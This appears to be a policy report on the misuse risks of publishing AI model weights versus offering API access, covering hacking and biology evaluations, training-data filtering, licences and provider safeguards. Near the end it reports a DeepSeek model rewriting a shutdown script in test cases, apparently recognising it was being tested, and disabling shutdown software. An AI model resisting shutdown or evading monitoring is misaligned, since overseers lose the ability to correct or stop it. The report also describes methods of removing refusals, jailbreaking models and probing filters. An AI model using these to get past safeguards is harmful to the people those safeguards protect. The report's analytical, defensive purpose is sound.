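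Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what was already available. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The comparison was uneven because only gpt-oss received the adverse training. The rival open models could probably have done better with the same training, in which case gpt-oss added even less than the scores suggest. But the team used fairly simple tools, and its hacking data contained no real-world vulnerabilities still unknown to defenders, so a more inventive attacker might have got more out of the model.

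### How far open models trail in hacking

A release adds most to misuse when the model is much more capable than the best one attackers can already download. The capability gap between open and closed models is therefore a rough upper limit on what a frontier developer would add by publishing its weights.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public measurement of this gap for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave two models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a website or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks needed only a general technical background, and eight needed the equivalent of ten or more years' experience in cybersecurity. AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. In one, called The Last Ones, a model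 must carry out a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but the new range understates its lag on The Last Ones. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was behind the frontier in hacking even when it was released.

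The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures come from advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models with other providers, so actual costs may differ. Price affects marginal risk because an attacker who pays 45 times less per task, as in the DeepSeek comparison, can make many more attempts on the same budget.

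AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. But its test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might not succeed against a well-protected company. AISI also used few networks, and when a model stalled, it could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The open models' catching up with a model from February doesn't indicate how long they will take to match those two.

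### Kimi K3 and the later estimates

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 that same month on The Last Ones and ExploitBench (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, using 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score for the leading US models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

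| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in the most severe kind of exploit | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 performed clearly better than the previous best open model and clearly worse than the closed ones. It also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, many failed attempts might expose the attacker, a risk the simulation does not measure.

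The table compares the models' capabilities rather than what a criminal can get them to do. The evaluators switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards were in place but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal with no special access, the practical difference may be much smaller than 76% against 32%.

The evaluators called their work preliminary and estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is consistent with their findings. Irregular, a security company, found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one of Irregular's test suites. On a harder set, Irregular recorded no verified solves by Kimi K3.

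The Decoder suggests that distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, could explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would have seen few good examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is unproven, but it is a reason not to infer a model's hacking ability from its general scores.

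Later estimates of the gap measure different things. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's results for both hacking and general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of tasks a model can complete, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days an open model took to reach an earlier frontier score. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, separates benchmarks with public questions from those with secret ones.

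| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Benchmark scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |

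The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that some of the shorter estimates are too short, perhaps because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Mozilla also reports that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. A single new closed model could change the fit, so the projection that open models would catch up in about 11 months is unreliable. For a developer worried about hacking, the better guide is the hacking figures, which show a lag of about half a year.

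These models make the reassuring part of OpenAI's 2025 result out of date. No model in those tests could get through a simulated network without hints. Eleven months later, a model that was about to be released for download got through a 32-step network. The networks differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But Epoch AI also reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Kapoor and colleagues had given a low estimate for this kind of threat because they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That access does little to protect users in the days between a fix becoming public and reaching them.

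Defenders also benefit from open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom the article also quotes, thinks this is overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, while defenders such as hospitals cannot. They disagree about how *p* changes after a release, which capability tests alone cannot settle.

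### A biology trial with people in a laboratory

In biology, the main uncertainty is whether a model's good answers help people do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet without AI and half to use it along with the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose safety classifiers were turned off. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

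Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

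So few people completed the core tasks that if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The result is still informative, because specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to succeed. Their predictions of the benefit were much too high, which is a reason to distrust confident guesses about how much AI helps a novice.

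The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The participants' AI models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised systems have since greatly reduced such errors. Fewer errors would help at a point where many participants got stuck. The novices also received only four hours of training in using AI, and nobody had modified the models to be more dangerous. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. The upper limit of 2.6 applies to the models and participants in the trial, and open models have had more than a year to catch up with those models.

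### How an estimate can go wrong

A model may do poorly on a dangerous task only because the testers did not try hard enough. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Zhang adds that Anthropic acknowledged the same month that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could at least keep monitoring that model after release, while a developer that publishes weights can rely only on the tests and whatever protection it has built into the model.

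A bad baseline can bias the estimate in either direction. Leaving out tools that attackers already have makes a release look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's outside biology tests, for example, omitted two rival open models because they came out after the analysis was complete. Including tools that attackers can't use makes the release look too safe. OpenAI's comparison included a version of o3 that never refuses, which hardly anyone outside the company could use. OpenAI treated it as a stand-in for what a skilled attacker might extract from the public version, which is reasonable only if the public version's safeguards are easy to get around.

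The method can also fail when every estimate is correct, because each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some scale of danger, everyone agrees that 70 would be intolerable, and each developer publishes only if its model adds no more than 3 points. After ten releases, the best open model can score 70 even though every developer has followed the rule. Something like this happened in The Last Ones, where the record for open models rose from step 11 with GLM-5.2 in June to step 17 with Kimi K3 in July.

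Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and recommended that developers consider an open model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about small increases. In the example, an absolute limit would stop the tenth release. Its developer could fairly object that the other nine had used up the permitted risk, and could point out that a competitor will soon publish a similar model anyway. Even so, withholding the model would gain time, and AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

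### Matching the tests to the danger

Few developers could afford to repeat OpenAI's procedure for every model, and doing so would waste money on a small model well behind existing open ones. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) sets out a way to decide how much testing is enough. The evaluator picks a test that is informative enough for the decision, provided no cheaper test would do as well. If the result is inconclusive or suggests a higher risk, or if the model scores too near the top for the test to be useful, the evaluator moves on to longer and more realistic tests. The evaluator stops when confident enough in the estimate. How to weigh what a test reveals against its burden remains an open problem.

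In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to published weights. They argue that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and don't account for the distinct risks of open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their proposed criteria, and most met none.

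Incentives probably explain part of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that developers currently have little reason to be open about how they manage these risks. A developer that publishes an alarming result gives others an argument against its release, and it can avoid this by not testing.

The timing of tests should also be proportionate to the risk. A model that might become the open-weight model most capable of hacking needs thorough tests early enough for the developer to act on the results. The British and American evaluators published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot released the weights four days later.

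## Releasing weights: safeguards that last after download

Some of a hosted model's protection is in its weights, such as a trained habit of refusing to write malware, and some is on the provider's computers. When a developer publishes the weights, it loses the second kind, which includes monitoring, filters, bans and repairs. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer cannot impose such controls on a copy that a malicious user runs privately. Tse and colleagues add that labelling is lost too. An API provider can mark every output as AI-generated, but someone running the model at home can leave the mark out.

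Very little protection may remain after a model is downloaded. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

Trained refusals remain in the weights after download, but they are easy to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can remove the wrapper, and Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on harmless data can do so by accident. Only one skilled team needs to remove the refusals, because it can publish the resulting model for everyone else. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested such models and found almost no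 guardrails left.

A safeguard that lasts therefore has to change what the model is able to do, or else influence the people who hold copies.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try not to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, who work at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this in biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). One learned from all the data, and others from data without the documents a filter flagged.

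The filter's first stage was a simple program that searched the training data for key terms, which a language model had listed from 24,453 documents about dual-use biology. More than 90% of the training documents passed this stage and needed no further check. The rest could go to a second stage, a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell worrying documents from general biology. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a short final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

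The team tested the models with a public multiple-choice test whose harmless questions stand in for knowledge that a bioweapons programme would need. The filtered models did much worse on it, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The team then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas people could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. This is a big improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. The experiment doesn't show how well the filtering would work against an attacker with far more text and computing power.

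The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied in a prompt, as a search tool would supply it. A second method, circuit breaking, helped with this. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material while processing other material normally. But none of the defences the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with outside information. This weakness is hard to fix because the same ability to use supplied information makes a filtered model useful to a legitimate virologist, who can give it the relevant papers.

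The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and the team did not train them to act as chatbots or agents. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which abilities. A list of terms may catch most of the content to remove when the concern is a body of specialist facts. It is less clear what to remove when the concern is a skill such as hacking, which draws on all of a model's knowledge of software.

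### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. The weights were on Hugging Face by early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training increased. The company traced this to security material in the text for an intermediate phase of training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

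Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version that had kept the security data, testing both on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to produce a working attack. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

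| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the security data lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, based on a comparison of the versions trained with and without it. Comparing the published model with K3 would not isolate this effect, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with substantially more computing power spent on later training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains. That extra training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security data and 47.7 without it. The removal therefore reduced the gain by about a sixth, and the model Moonshot published is still far better at hacking than K3.

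Even the 9.5-point difference may be partly luck. The four percentages match 7, 19, 17 and 18 tasks solved out of 21, although a test of 42 or 63 tasks could also produce them. If there were 21 tasks, the removal lowered the model's score by only two tasks, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The comparison also measures the model only as released, so Moonshot's figures don't show whether an attacker could put the missing knowledge back, which is what O'Brien and colleagues examined. Moonshot had a less favourable starting point than they did, because K3 had already learned whatever its original training data contained about security.

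Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what any existing model could do, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier adds that Moonshot ranked K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard does not account for the filters and account bans around the closed models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners, on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, notes that the model refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not have to modify it or get around any safeguard, and that each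 successful attack cost about $42.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a with-and-without comparison, which few developers do. But developers should not rely on late removal of security data to make a strong coding model safe to release.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach leaves the knowledge in place and tries to make the safeguard hard to remove. During training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until that fine-tuning does little to remove the safeguard. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024) presented such a method as the first to withstand its authors' rigorous attacks.

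Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested the method in December 2024 and found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and also damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities, according to a summary by O'Brien and colleagues. Another team confirmed the finding in 2025.

Claims of this kind have failed repeatedly, for a fairly general reason. The inventors of a defence test it against the attacks they have thought of, with particular settings, while an attacker can vary everything until something works. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual evaluations can make reviewers think a safeguard is more durable than it is. They also report that "unlearning", which is meant to delete knowledge from a finished model, has tended to hide the knowledge instead, and that a tiny amount of training on unrelated text has brought it back. Tests that focus on fine-tuning may also miss other attacks. In *Open-Weight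 LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning to raise the attack success rate against safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Later work has made some progress. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood attacks more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after training, and circuit breaking covered part of what filtering missed. For now, developers can reasonably expect tamper-resistant training to make attacks harder, but nobody can say with much confidence how much harder. They shouldn't publish a model that would be unacceptable without that training.

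### Removable parts and companion filters

In principle, a developer could confine a dangerous ability to one part of the network during training and delete that part before publishing. It could then keep the complete model on its own computers for vetted users, without paying for two training runs. The evidence for such modules is much more limited than the evidence for filtering. The method also works only if the ability can be separated from the rest, and Moonshot's experience suggests that hacking and ordinary programming are closely mixed. An attacker could also try to retrain the missing part, so the developer would have to test the reduced model as it would a filtered one.

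A companion filter is a separate program that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Mistral, a French developer, published one called Shieldstral in 2026. It is a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, and Mistral says it matches models seven times its size, according to The Next Web.

Anyone running the main model can leave the filter out, so it does nothing against a criminal with their own copy. It is useful to a business that builds an open model into a product and does not want its customers to misuse it, because customers who only have access to the product cannot switch the filter off. It also gives the business some protection if its own fine-tuning has accidentally weakened the model's refusals. Many people will use an open model through somebody else's product, so a developer has good reason to publish a filter with the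 weights and make it easy to install.

### Licences and what becomes of them

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it mainly deters people whom the developer can find and who have something to lose. LLM-jp, a Japanese research group, chose a standard licence without use restrictions for this reason. Its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that such restrictions constrain responsible users, while people who intend harm may ignore them.

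Developers differ on whether to restrict use through a model's licence, and some have changed their minds. Google released the weights of Gemma 2 under its own terms, with a list of prohibited uses (*The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026), but released Gemma 4 31B under the standard Apache 2.0 licence (*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, 2026). *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0 grants such broad, unconditional rights that it leaves no legal room for limits on use. In its survey, 17.8% of models had customised licences with acceptable-use terms, and another 3.4% were Gemma models with a separate policy.

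Restrictions may also serve the developer's business more than public safety. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the Kimi K3 licence requires some companies that host the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds to carry branding. Such terms can be worth enforcing because the companies they cover are large and visible.

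When people build new models from old ones, the weights carry over automatically, but use restrictions stay visible only if each new publisher restates them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined more than 2.1 million public model repositories on Hugging Face from October 2025. They identified 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of fine-tuning, merging and other changes.

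The share of descendants that still showed the restrictions halved about every 1.3 steps. Xu and colleagues also found that an outsider could judge from the public record what terms applied to 38% of models one step from the original. That figure rose and fell over the next few steps, then dropped to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh.

These figures concern public evidence, and a restriction may still legally bind someone whose model page doesn't mention it. But an honest company cannot follow terms it has never seen, and a developer will find it harder to complain. Some labels are also misleading. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found model families in which a non-commercial licence had turned into the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from datasets through models to applications, and in 91,067 of them a component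 with an unknown licence led to a product with a definite one. It advises anyone who needs compliance to add a contract or gated access.

Hosting platforms are in the best position to fix this, since most people find models through them. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub show the licences of a model's ancestors beside its own and warn when they conflict. Xu and colleagues simulated two stronger rules. Filling in a model's missing terms from its parents makes little difference unless enforcement is almost perfect, because some model families have no terms to inherit. Requiring every publisher to declare terms, including for those families, helps even with moderate enforcement.

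The loss does not seem to be an unavoidable effect of openness. Xu and colleagues found that on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, restrictive licences became somewhat less common along chains of packages but did not collapse in the same way. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. Most of the remedy for models is therefore routine record-keeping, which a platform can require as a condition of uploading.

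### Marks of origin

A developer can also try to build evidence of origin into the model itself. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that can show that a text or picture came from AI. A fingerprint is an identifying signal in a model that can show that another model derives from it. Tse and colleagues describe both as emerging techniques that are harder to sustain in open models than behind an API, because people who have the weights can remove or bypass these signals by changing the weights or how they run the model.

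Unlike a label, a fingerprint could let a platform recognise a Kimi derivative from its weights and restore the missing licence terms without relying on the uploader's honesty. Xu and colleagues call for signals of this kind that carry over from a model to its derivatives. However, a fingerprint identifies the model, not the person using it. After a fraud, investigators might learn from it which model the criminal used, but with a million copies in circulation, that would narrow the search very little. A missing fingerprint proves nothing either, because the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to remove it.

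### A checklist for release

A developer that intends to publish weights should settle these matters before the upload, while it can still change its mind.

1. Test the model without its protection. The testers should strip and fine-tune it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and give it search tools and relevant documents. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers do this comprehensively. Tse and colleagues would allow full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for modified versions too, and would set the danger threshold lower than for an API. Outside evaluators also need time: AISI published its results on K3.1 Pro about a month after anyone could download it.

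2. Write down what the tests found. The documentation should state what the developer removed from the training data, how the model scored with and without the removal, which kinds of attack the testers tried and how much effort they spent. A claim that a model "resists tampering" is of little use unless readers know how much tampering it resisted. Details that would serve as instructions for an attacker can go to trusted evaluators instead.

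3. Choose a licence the developer is prepared to enforce. If it would never act on a use restriction, a standard licence is simpler for everyone. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, warns in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that unfamiliar and unclear custom licences add legal risk. The Linux Foundation released a licence framework designed for models, OpenMDW 1.1, in May 2026. A developer that does want restrictions should put them in a machine-readable form and tell adapters exactly what to copy.

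4. Make arrangements with the hosting platforms. The developer should know whom to call about a dangerous derivative, what the platform will remove and how quickly. It should ask for visible lineage and licence information on derivatives, and publish checksums, short codes computed from the files, so that users can tell the official weights from an altered copy. Companies that run the model for others should receive the companion filter and recommended settings before launch.

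5. Name an incident contact. A developer that cannot see how people use its model depends on others to report trouble. It needs an address that somebody reads, a way to receive sensitive reports privately, and a named person with the authority to issue a warning or a new version.

6. Pay for follow-up. Staff can examine popular derivatives and watch for abuse on the developer's own hosted version, which Tse and colleagues suggest as an indirect sign of what people do with downloaded copies. They should repeat the worst-case tests when better attack methods or tools appear. The results cannot bring the published weights back, but they can tell deployers what to guard against and show whether the developer should publish its next model at all.

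## Offering an API: controlling users and checking the provider

A developer that sells access to a model through an API can monitor use, apply filters, ban users and repair the model, all protections it would lose by publishing the weights. These protections cost money to run, and because of them honest customers lose some privacy, wait longer and are sometimes wrongly refused. They also leave one company deciding who may use the model and for what, while outsiders struggle to check how well it decides.

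### Structured access

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this approach and made the first full case for it. At the time, people who worried about dangerous AI research mostly debated which information to publish, such as a model's weights or training code. Shevlane pointed out that weights are also a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, and so keep some control over what they do with it.

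Shevlane argued that publishing only part of the information doesn't give the same control, because any amount that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to make it generate text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot.

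Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what purpose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version. OpenAI's early use controls for GPT-3 allowed some uses outright, such as picking keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and required case-by-case review of applications that wrote social media posts. OpenAI could enforce the ban on spam by turning down the application or closing the account, so GPT-3 itself did not have to recognise spam.

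### One request, from sign-up to suspension

A security consultant who wants a hosted model to write a test attack on a client's web server first needs an account. An email address and a payment card are quick to supply, but a criminal can fake or steal both. An identity document is harder to fake, but some honest people have none or would rather not hand it over. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a compromise in which the company can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of access or an account operating from a country it does not serve, and bans accounts that fail. This spares most customers the trouble, but the consultant might lose access mid-job while on a business trip to China.

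Identity checks also establish only who opened the account. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, obtained AI keys in several of the break-ins Anthropic describes. These keys are codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. One attacker used a stolen key against other organisations for about three weeks, and the requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

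The consultant then accepts the contract terms, which forbid attacks on systems without the owner's permission. These terms stop few criminals, but they give the provider clear grounds for closing an account. If the provider reviews sensitive applications in advance, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, the consultant also has to wait for approval.

An API provider can use one filter to screen requests before the model runs and another to screen the answers. Neither filter can verify that a client has agreed to a consultant's security test, because the text of an authorised attack may be identical to that of a criminal one. The provider therefore has to refuse some consultants or help some criminals.

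Even a good filter can block far more legitimate requests than criminal ones. Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day, 100 of them criminal. A filter that catches 95% of the criminal requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop 95 criminal requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones. Spending ten minutes reviewing each blocked request would take about 850 staff hours a day, or more than 100 people working full-time. Providers can relax the filter for selected defenders, but then they have to identify them.

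Filters check requests one at a time, so a criminal can split an attack into steps that each look harmless. To detect the pattern, the provider has to keep and compare logs, which means customers' confidential text stays on the provider's computers. Shevlane thought monitoring could preserve privacy but listed how to do this as an open question. Anthropic's cases show how much a provider can learn. Its investigators describe camera footage that a user had uploaded to track one person in Chengdu, and working passwords for a Russian government database.

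If an investigation finds abuse, the provider suspends the account. Suspension takes seconds, but a mistaken one can shut down a customer's product, and it does the most harm when the customer cannot easily switch providers. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all the accounts together. This works better against networks of fake accounts than banning them one by one, but a wrong attribution affects many more people.

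The last step is repair. A provider can change a filter for every customer at once, as Anthropic did when it brought back Fable 5. Repairs can also take away features that honest developers use for harmless reasons. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that precede the model's reasoning in a long conversation, because attackers had used such edits to make the model reveal that reasoning.

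### How much the provider's safeguards add

The clearest recent measurement of the effect of guardrails comes from DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. DeepSeek hosts the model behind its own guardrails and also publishes the weights, which anyone can run without the guardrails. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports tests of the model with and without guardrails in hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

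In the tests of loss of control, the model sometimes faced a script that would shut it down. Guardrails reduced how often it rewrote the script from 40% of the relevant cases to 12%. This is a large reduction, but 12% is still a high rate for this kind of behaviour. If an agent faced ten such situations, each with an independent 12% risk, the chance of at least one rewrite would be about 72%.

The exact percentages may not hold in ordinary use, because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. The results don't indicate whether they would be higher or lower. However, the behaviour has appeared more than once. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

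Concordia AI also tried adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes approach after each failure. These attacks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails raised its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Where they helped least, they apparently made up less than half of the loss. An API provider's filters can thus make a weakly protected model much safer, though still not safe against a persistent attacker.

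DeepSeek seems to have drawn the same distinction. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, a model that passes review for hosting still needs separate approval before DeepSeek publishes its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### What threat reports can and cannot reveal

Laboratory tests measure how a safeguard performs against testers, while providers' threat reports describe real offenders. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and attempted biological misuse.

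One operator, whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage, had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the operator had attacked or planned to attack. Anthropic shut the operation down and shared what it had learned, but by then the operator had stolen a database with more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. A provider may need to see much of an attack before it can recognise it, so suspension often limits harm that has already begun.

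Anthropic found no hacking operations that used Fable or Mythos and points to the stronger safeguards on those models. That explanation is plausible, but Fable 5 was on sale for only part of the period, and the findings exclude any operations that went undetected.

Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical. Readers can't use them to calculate a rate of misuse or to learn how many customers Anthropic suspended by mistake. A rise in the number of cases could mean more crime or better detection. Criminals who switch from the API to an open-weight model also disappear from the provider's records, so a provider can reduce misuse of its own service while the total harm stays the same.

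### How control leaks

A persistent attacker can test a filter repeatedly to find requests that get through. Anthropic watched one AI laboratory send more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. The filters rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the tricks that had worked in a larger campaign. A filter that stopped 99.9% of 12,000 tricks would still leave the attacker about 12 to use.

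Users can also weaken a model's safeguards through a fine-tuning service. Shevlane proposed that the developer vet each modification for safety before carrying it out. Because even harmless training data can weaken refusals, the provider has to test the altered model as well as check the data. Unlike a developer that has published weights, the provider can keep its filters around the altered model.

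Theft of the weights removes every control at once. In one respect, this is worse for the public than an open release, because the thief has the model while researchers and defenders do not, and the developer may not know about the theft.

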